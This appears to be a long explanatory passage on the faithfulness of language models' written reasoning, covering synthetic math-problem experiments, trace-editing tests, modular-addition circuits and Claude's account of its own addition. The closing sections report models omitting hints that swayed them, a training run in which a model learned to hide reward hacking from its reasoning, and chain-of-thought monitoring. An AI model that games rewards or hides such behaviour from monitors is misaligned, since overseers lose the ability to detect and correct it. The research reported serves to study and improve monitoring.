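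The solver does all arithmetic modulo 23, dividing each result by 23 and keeping only the remainder. Every quantity is therefore a whole number from 0 to 22, and a small network can learn all the sums it needs.

The third column describes a *dependency graph*, which has a point for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it. Following the arrows backwards from the question gives the five quantities a solver needs. The reference solution leaves out the walruses because they are not among these five. The problem never states the quantities in steps 4 and 5, so the solver has to infer them from how habitats contain animals and animals contain organs.

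Only one order of steps works here, but larger problems often allow several, so the checker tests for trace validity rather than a trace match. It accepts a solution if the solution defines every name before using it, every step uses exactly its inputs in the dependency graph, the arithmetic is right, and the last step gives the quantity in the question. A solution that used the number of manatees in step 4 instead of the number of salivary glands would fail, even though both are 21.

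### The case that the model plans

Ye and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. (The manatee problem has five.) Their model solved 99.1 per cent of new problems with 15 operations and 76.8 per cent of those with 23, counting only solutions in which every step was valid. No test problem shared a solution template, meaning the solution with its names and numbers removed, with any training problem. There are at least 7 billion templates for 15 operations, so the model could not have memorised them all.

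The solutions also contained almost no unnecessary steps. Ye and colleagues took this as a sign of planning, because a model that writes from left to right has to leave out unneeded quantities before it has written the later steps.

They then looked for the plan in the network's hidden states. They cut the text off at a chosen point, added the name of a quantity, and trained a linear decoder on the last layer to answer a question about that quantity. (They also had to train a small adjustment to the input layer, since the network had never met text in this form.) There were six questions:

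- Does the answer require this quantity?
- Does it depend on a certain other quantity?
- Has the solution computed it yet?
- What is its value?
- Could the next step compute it?
- Could the next step compute it, and does the answer require it?

The decoder identified the required quantities before the first word of the solution, with 99.8 per cent accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7 per cent on those with 23. Another decoder identified which quantities depended on which with about 99 per cent accuracy, even before the question appeared in the text. The same procedure worked much less well on a transformer with random weights, so the decoders' accuracy came at least partly from what the trained model had learned.

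Two further results make the decoded plan more convincing. In a 20-layer network, the early layers registered required quantities close to the question and later layers registered those further back, as they would if the network followed the arrows backwards a little at a time. The decoder's errors also matched the model's. On questions of an unfamiliar kind, the model sometimes computed quantities it didn't need, and the decoder had correctly marked only 32 to 49 per cent of these as unnecessary, against 93 to 96 per cent accuracy over all quantities. This is only a correlation between the hidden state and the written solution. A stronger test would change the hidden state and check whether the solution changed to match.

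In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to nearly everything else. He called the problems gibberish and said the claim of diversity was the reverse of the truth, since 7 billion templates allow only four or five choices per operation. The longer test problems differed from the training problems only in length. The arithmetic also has no connection with real quantities. In Davis's example, if seven children have 20 cookies each, they have two cookies in total.

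These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about language models trained on ordinary text. They matter less for a study of traces, because the uniformity makes a checker possible. Davis did accept that the model wrote the shortest solutions, and thought the evidence of planning in the hidden states followed from that. How to interpret the short solutions therefore matters a good deal.

### Right answers after wrong steps

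Ye and colleagues counted only fully valid solutions, so their scores did not measure how often a right answer followed a wrong step. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights by the same recipe and scored its answers and traces separately, using 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. Overall accuracy across the training range rounded to 100 per cent.

| Operations | Correct answers | Invalid traces among these | Share of these invalid traces that pass every check of syntax and arithmetic |
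|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The last column shows that, at 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces that reach correct answers parse properly and contain no arithmetic errors. A reader can find the mistake in these traces only by comparing each step with the problem.

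The compounding of rare errors explained part of the fall in validity on longer traces in the maze experiments, but it explains almost none of the fall here. At 15 operations, 98.8 per cent of all traces were valid, which means about 0.08 per cent of operations had an error if errors are independent. At that rate, 98 per cent of traces with 23 operations would have been valid. Only 42 per cent were, so the model was making errors more than 40 times as often per operation.

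Most traces that pass the syntax and arithmetic checks and reach the right answer after a wrong step do so because the numbers in the problem made the error harmless. At 23 operations, 377 of these traces used a wrong input. In 234 of them, the wrong input had the same value as the right one or led to the same result, and in another 119 a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. One trace calculated the number of cells in a cheetah using the cells of the wrong organ, but the cheetah had no organs of the right kind, so the product was zero either way.

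In such cases the answer follows from the trace as written. The trace is a bad derivation, but it gives no sign that the model found its answer another way. Most of the remaining invalid traces did not parse, often because they used an undefined symbol, and it is harder to tell what the model did in those cases.

Some of the decline may be specific to this model. Only 39.7 per cent of its solutions to the hardest problems had both a correct answer and a valid trace, whereas Ye and colleagues reported 76.8 per cent. A second run of the same recipe got 47.3 per cent of the answers right, compared with 58.0 per cent for the first. But the share of correct answers with a valid trace varied less, at 68 per cent in both runs and 71 per cent in a run twice as long.

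### Swapped and scrambled solutions

Puduppully and colleagues also changed the training solutions. Some models learned from swapped traces, as in the maze experiments. Others learned from solutions that began with a scrambled block, in which the tokens of the first few sentences appeared in random order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
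|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

None of the models with scrambled or swapped training solutions produced a valid trace. The model trained on swapped traces scored 81.7 per cent, lower than the model that wrote no solution at all (last row). Both averages overstate how well the models handled longer problems, because most problems in the training range are short. The swapped model solved every problem with four operations but only 37 per cent of those with ten. Beyond the training range, it did little better than a program that always answers zero, which is right about 15 per cent of the time because multiplying by zero cancels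 the result of all earlier steps.

So the swapped traces did not help with arithmetic, although they had greatly helped the maze models trained from scratch. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a new type of maze changes the layout of a fixed grid, while a longer arithmetic problem needs more sequential steps. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to output something.

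Scrambling 10 per cent of the sentences in the solutions did no measurable harm, though this always meant at least one whole sentence and on average about a fifth of the tokens. A likely reason is that the first step of a solution can't depend on an earlier one, so it often just copies a number from the problem, and that number is still there to look up.

On problems with 15 operations, the model did much worse with 30 per cent scrambled than with correct solutions, but three times as well as with no solutions. Puduppully and colleagues give an example where two later steps use the values B = 13 and K = 22. Both letters appear only in the scrambled block, yet both values are correct for the quantities the later steps need. In another example, the first legible step takes a wrong value from the block, and the error carries into the answer.

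Like the program Levy and colleagues describe, which disguises its numbers, the model seems to store intermediate results in text that is useless as an explanation. An experimenter could test this by changing the 13 in the block to another number and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Two examples are too few to establish how often this happens.

### Do short solutions show planning?

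All the solutions in Ye and colleagues' training data were as short as possible, so the model may have just been imitating its examples. To test this, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40 per cent of this model's solutions were minimal, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original model. Most of that 40 per cent is explained by the 38 per cent of problems that contained nothing to leave out.

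This shows that the model learns from its examples whether to leave out unnecessary steps, but not how the original model decides which steps to leave out. The researchers needed a different test for that. In every training problem, the question asks for the one quantity that nothing else depends on, such as the organs per marsh. A model could therefore write a minimal solution by always working towards that quantity, without using the question to choose its steps.

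They made two changes to the problems to separate the two possibilities. First, they added more irrelevant facts but still asked about the final quantity. The solutions remained mostly minimal, with unnecessary steps in only 0.4 to 1.3 per cent of correctly answered problems. Second, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a randomly chosen quantity. In problems generated with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent, and in the versions with more irrelevant facts it rose from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent.

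Between 89 and 97 per cent of the extra steps led towards the original final quantity, although only 18 to 28 per cent of the available steps did. If the manatee problem required only the number of salivary glands, a typical error would be to go on to compute the organs, while still ignoring the walruses.

Puduppully and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that minimality in iGSM is a property of how the generator poses its questions. When the question changed, a model that always worked towards the final quantity would have added unnecessary steps to nearly every solution. This model added them in fewer than one in ten of the problems it got right. Even if all its wrong answers also contained unnecessary steps, about two thirds of its solutions would have been minimal. So the question guides the model's choice of steps most of the time, though the model sometimes still works towards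 the familiar end point. Ye and colleagues had already run much the same test and found up to about half an unnecessary quantity per solution on their hardest problems.

Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and that they did not measure whether the traces were faithful. They also don't extend their results to the largest current models, which they say would have to be tested directly.

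### Changing one value in a written trace

Testing whether a written trace is faithful requires an intervention, but a crude one can give misleading results. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) blocked two models' access to their entire chains of thought and measured how much the answers shifted. The answers shifted less for the model whose reasoning more often contained an acknowledgment of a hint's influence, the opposite of what they expected.

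A more precise intervention changes a single value in the text. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 open-weight language models, on four tasks where a program can calculate the answer that should follow from the changed value. In one task, the model reads some short code and an input, writes the value of each variable as the code runs, and then gives the result. If the code sets y = x + 1 and returns y × 2, and the input is x = 3, the model should write y = 4 and answer 8. The researchers change the 4 to a 7, put the edited trace at the start of the model's reply, and let the model write only the final answer. If the model relies on its trace, it should now answer 14.

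In another task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In the other two tasks, the model checks a claim through a series of yes-or-no questions and checks a statement against a table. The table below shows how often the final answer followed from the intermediate text in the first two tasks, before and after the edit.

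| Model | Code, before | Code, after | Grading, before | Grading, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 26% | 26% | 44% | 26% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 55% | 35% | 63% | 71% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 66% | 27% | 85% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 47% | 70% | 77% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 74% | 17% | 83% | 83% |

Of the five models, the largest gave answers that agreed with its code traces most often before the edit and least often after it. Someone who compared traces with answers only before the edit would have judged it the most faithful. It behaved quite differently on the grading task, probably because the grade is just a count of the checklist, while a capable model can work out what short code returns without a trace. Across all 12 models, requiring the answer to follow from the text both before and after the edit lowered the score by an average of 18 to 24 percentage points on three of the tasks and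 by 7 on the table task.

The right answer is arguably 8, since the edited trace contradicts the code and a careful person who noticed would trust the code. Somov and colleagues therefore told two of the models, in increasingly strong terms, that someone might have edited the trace and that the trace took priority. This made no difference to Qwen-3 8B on the code task, where its answers followed from the trace both before and after the edit in 30 per cent of cases under all three sets of instructions. Fine-tuning it to prefer answers that followed the edit raised this share to 37 per cent on the code task and from 52 to 73 per cent on the grading task. The researchers did not report these tests for the largest model.

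Somov and colleagues also had models pass the intermediate text to a program that computed the final answer. In most cases the gap between the two scores shrank to less than 3 points. They took this partly as evidence that the models had found the last step hard to compute and partly, on the code task, as evidence that the models had been skipping the trace. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because copying the trace into a program both spares the model the calculation and prevents it from ignoring the trace. Doubling 7 is easy, though, so the second explanation is more plausible for code like the example above. Having a program compute the last step makes the answer depend on the trace, just as changes to the list depend on a sorting policy's instructions.

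### Counting only the correct runs

Somov and colleagues also found that models followed edits that spoiled a correct trace more often than edits that repaired a wrong one. Some or all of this difference may come from the problems rather than the direction of the edit. The experimenters could repair only traces that a model had got wrong, and those probably came from harder problems.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, study a more common version of this difficulty. Some researchers measure faithfulness only on problems the model answered correctly. This seems sensible because a response to an edit is hard to interpret when the original answer was already wrong, but it also changes which problems are included in the measurement.

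Counting only the problems a model answers correctly can make it look more faithful than it is. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The model answers 90 per cent of the easy problems correctly and responds properly to an edit in 70 per cent of them. For the hard problems, the figures are 10 and 30 per cent. The model then responds properly in 50 per cent of all problems, but in 66 per cent of the ones it answers correctly, because nine out of ten of those are easy.

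In general, let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model responds properly to the edit and 0 otherwise. Scoring only the correct runs changes the result by

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov(A, C) is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to occur together. In the example, A and C are both 1 in 33 per cent of cases, while independence would give 25 per cent. The covariance is 0.08, and dividing by 0.5 gives the 16 points. The formula needs no assumptions about why the two go together.

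To measure the effect, Pan and Pan generated small arithmetic problems as dependency graphs. A program could override one intermediate value and recompute everything after it, so the correct new answer was known even when the model had got the original problem wrong. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company ZhipuAI, responded properly in 50.7 per cent of all 1,000 problems and in 58.1 per cent of those it had first answered correctly, a difference of 7.4 points (95 per cent interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models showed differences of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the first two could be due to chance.

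Harder problems account for some of this. Differences in the number of operations that the program could alter explain about 43 per cent of GLM-5.3's gap, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. Part of the rest may come from the experiment's design, because they gave the model each altered problem as a separate task instead of editing a solution it had already written. To respond properly, the model had to solve a second, very similar problem, and a model that is good at the first will tend to be good at the second, however it uses its written steps. The formula still holds, but the 7.4 points may not carry over to experiments that edit a model's own text.

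Pan and Pan looked at 18 papers and found several rules for deciding which runs to count, sometimes within the same paper. They recommend scoring every run where an exact answer to the edited problem exists, and otherwise stating which runs the score covers.

In iGSM, the percentage of valid traces depends heavily on whether it is calculated over correct answers or over all traces. At 23 operations in Puduppully and colleagues' main run, 68 per cent of correct answers came with a valid trace, but only 42 per cent of all traces were valid. The first figure measures how reliably a correct answer indicates valid steps, and the second measures how often the model writes a valid solution.

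## Addition in language models and the method they say they used

A language model can answer a short sum without writing any steps, then describe its method if asked. To check that description, researchers have to find the method inside the network. They first found such methods in much smaller networks, which learned only to add two numbers and wrote no explanations.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

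These networks learned addition modulo a fixed number p, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with p = 59 that got every test sum right. An investigator can often catch a network using an unexpected method by testing it on longer lists or longer carries. That is impossible here because there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, and two networks can agree on all of them while using different algorithms.

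Inside the networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, the numbers 0 to 58 lay on circles. The number a sat at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k set the spacing between neighbouring numbers. Nanda and colleagues had already found a network that adds two such angles, a method now called the Clock. It has to multiply coordinates, since cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The network gives each candidate answer c a score and picks the highest:

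Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The second method, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, and their midpoint lies in the direction 15°, about a quarter of the way out from the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 6 lies near the edge at 195°. Both sums equal 1, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30° (twice 195° is a full turn plus 30°), which is where the 1 is. The score is

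Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The correct answers to four sums on the clock face get these scores:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows the numbers are opposite each other, so both midpoints fall on the centre and the Pizza can't distinguish the sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings and adding up the scores. One network had circles with k = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that are ten apart, the first factor is 0.93 on the first circle, 0.03 on the second and 0.13 on the third, so the first circle largely determines the answer.

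### Measurements that separate them

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. Attention can supply the multiplication that the Clock needs. A network with fixed attention has to rely mainly on units that set negative values to zero. Two such units together can compute an absolute value, and absolute values are enough for the Pizza because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t.

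The researchers used two measurements to tell the methods apart. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether a small change to the first number's position affects a score in the same way as the same change to the second's. The two effects should match in the Pizza, where the score depends only on the midpoint. In the Clock, the effect of moving one number depends on where the other one is. *Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread over all pairs. It is near zero if the difference alone determines the score, as in the Pizza.

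| Measurement | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers kept a single circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it got no sums right at certain differences between the two numbers. The Pizza formula predicts these failures. With one circle isolated, that formula also explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Someone who had tried only the Clock might have settled for 75. (The same danger arises in in-context regression, where more than one scripted method fits the predictions well.)

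The fixed-attention network had three more circles, on which nearly opposite numbers sat close together. These circles look as if they help with the sums that the Pizza algorithm handles worst, but they contributed little to the answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they were left over from an earlier stage of training. Someone who found them by inspection could easily have built an explanation around them.

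Networks trained with partial attention fell between the two designs. More attention made the Clock more likely, and wider networks needed more attention to switch to it. But most networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers on near-perfect circles, and the share was 6 to 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work.

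*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a gap in the account of the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had run one layer on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this doesn't show how the layer does it. The later paper explains the step as a form of numerical integration. So even in an algorithm that seems fully worked out, a single step can produce the expected answers by an unknown method.

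Others doubt that the two methods are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders together identify a number. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the circles together identify one of them. This describes both methods fairly, just as "insertion sort" fairly describes two programs that move their pointers differently. But we still need to distinguish the two methods to predict which sums a network will get wrong when some of its circles are removed.

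### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models are much harder to analyze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. A single unit in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a *replacement model*, which imitates the model's layers of units with 30 million *features*. Only a small number of features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name.

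To work out what the arithmetic features respond to, the team gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for sums that end in 5 would appear as evenly spaced diagonal stripes. They then drew an *attribution graph* for 36 + 59, which traces how strongly each active feature drives the next, and removed the features and links that contributed little. Two paths stood out:

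| Stage | Path for the rough size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | add something near 57 | add something that ends in 9 |
| Combining the two | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. Neither path carries a digit. The rough estimate determines whether the answer is 85 or 95, as the carried 1 does in schoolbook addition.

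The researchers also asked Claude for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They redrew the graph for this longer prompt and found the same features active, so the question had not led the model to use a different method. The reply is right that the model combines the 6 with the 9, but the graph contains nothing like carrying the 1.

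Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the way models are trained. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the schoolbook method. It learns to add through whatever adjustments make its answers more accurate. Nothing in ordinary training makes the explanation match the method the model uses. Claude also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer. If Claude had written out the carrying first, it could have used the carried 1 to produce later words, and its description might have been accurate.

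### Testing the paths

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself. In a simpler case, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph contained an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model did take the step a person would expect, but it also used a shortcut that led more directly from Dallas to Austin.

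The researchers tested the addition features on a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. The feature for 6 + 9 was active again, although the text contained no sum. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last-digit path sets the year's final digit.

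This is good evidence that the feature sets the last digit, and that Claude reuses it well beyond arithmetic exercises. It is weak evidence about whether Claude carries, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 9 both carry a 1 and the schoolbook method would also have given 1998. The team's other interventions on addition did indicate that the rough path and the last-digit path contribute separately. A more direct test would replace the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 2 + 3 during the sum 36 + 59. Both pairs have sums ending in 5, but only 6 + 9 carries a 1. Claude should still answer 95 if it relies on the two paths, but 85 if it carries.

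The method could miss a carry, because it leaves part of the computation unseen. The replacement model doesn't fully reproduce Claude, and the graph represents the difference with *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they present are successful ones. Some of the agreement in the interventions is automatic because the procedure holds earlier activations fixed, so they put most weight on changes in the model's actual output, such as the change from 1995 to 1998.

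### Heuristics, helices and carries

Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models differently. According to the summary in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), they concluded that models have no general algorithm for it. Instead, sets of neurons each apply a rule of thumb, and many such rules combine to produce the answer. Anthropic's graph for 36 + 59 fits this account well. Each feature pushes towards a range of answers or a final digit, and almost none represents the whole sum until the last layers.

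The trigonometric account starts from how models store numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix, a curve that circles while moving forwards. They also found that a model combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and that the helix plays a causal role in addition. The circles repeat at intervals such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a number's position on the circle of period 10 gives its last digit.

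One account describes how a model stores numbers and the other describes what its neurons do with them, so the two are easier to reconcile than they first appear. A rule of thumb about last digits could use the circle of period 10, and a rough estimate could use the forward movement or a circle with a long period. The disagreement is over whether the parts form a procedure that would work on any sum, and longer numbers are the obvious test. *Rethinking Evaluation* reports a case in which the circles a model used to represent remainders improved, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits.

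*Close enough?* also mentions evidence of methods closer to schoolbook addition. One group found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as a single token. Wen and colleagues describe an internal carry signal in long additions. Noise can push this signal across the boundary between two digits, which makes the answer off by one. So a description of carrying could be wrong for Claude 3.5 Haiku on two-digit numbers and roughly right for another model on ten-digit ones. Since small networks trained on the same sums can end up with different algorithms, there is no reason to expect every language model to use the same method.

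*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that the model Llama-3.1-8B adds months, weekdays and hours using its ordinary base-10 addition, the result that gives *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) its subtitle. To find the month five months after October, it would therefore compute 10 + 5 = 15 and then convert 15 into March. Language models represent months, weekdays and hours on circles with 12, 7 and 24 positions, and researchers had expected them to use those circles to add, much as the Clock does. An investigator could decode the circle of months from the model and still be wrong about how the model adds them.

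### Hints that models leave out

Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 after it had given its answer. Deployed models usually write their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it can also leave out something that affected the answer more.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

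These figures measure how often the models left the hint out of their written reasoning. The rest of that reasoning may still have contributed to the answer, since a model might work through a question and use the hint only to settle a doubt. But a reader who wanted to know why the model chose that option would usually have missed the decisive reason. The models mentioned the hint even less often on a harder set of questions. This doesn't show that written reasoning is unreliable for difficult work, because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing any steps, however hard the question is.

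### A penalty on the written reasoning

Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug.

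Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures for a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

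Suppose that the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, and that there were 100 hacks at the start. The three figures then imply that the model's reasoning mentioned about 89 of them and was silent about 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, with about 80 mentioned and 46 silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though hacking increased. One that read each piece of reasoning closely could still have caught nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end of the run.

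Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The same weakness appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded maze models only for their plans, but with the penalty, training acted directly on the text and taught the model to leave out evidence of hacking.

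### When a model has to write its steps

Written reasoning can still be useful to someone looking for misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reports that a frontier model's reasoning often contained explicit plans to subvert a task. An older model, GPT-4o, read this reasoning during a training run and was very good at detecting reward hacking in programming tasks, much better than a monitor that had only the frontier model's actions and outputs. For monitoring, the text only has to reveal bad intentions often enough to be worth reading. This is a lower standard than an explanation of an algorithm has to meet, because it doesn't require a complete account of the computation.

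There is most reason to read the text when the task is too hard to do without writing, as the longer grade-school problems were for small models, because some intermediate results then have to pass through the text. Claude needed no written steps to add 36 and 59, and a model needs none to follow a hint, so in both cases the text could differ from the computation. The same was probably true of the short code on which the largest model mostly ignored edits to its trace.

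The scrambled grade-school solutions suggest that text a model needs may still be unreadable. For a monitor to work, the model would have to both use the text and write it in ordinary language.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines both conditions through two rough measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning. Models that predict ordinary text better can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Control also varies between companies, and Cheng notes that Gemini models have more of it than OpenAI's. The UK AI Security Institute's *How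 AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that its own pre-release tests also point to a decline in monitorability.

A developer can easily check the first condition for a particular task by having the model answer with and without written reasoning and comparing the scores. If the model does nearly as well without the reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.
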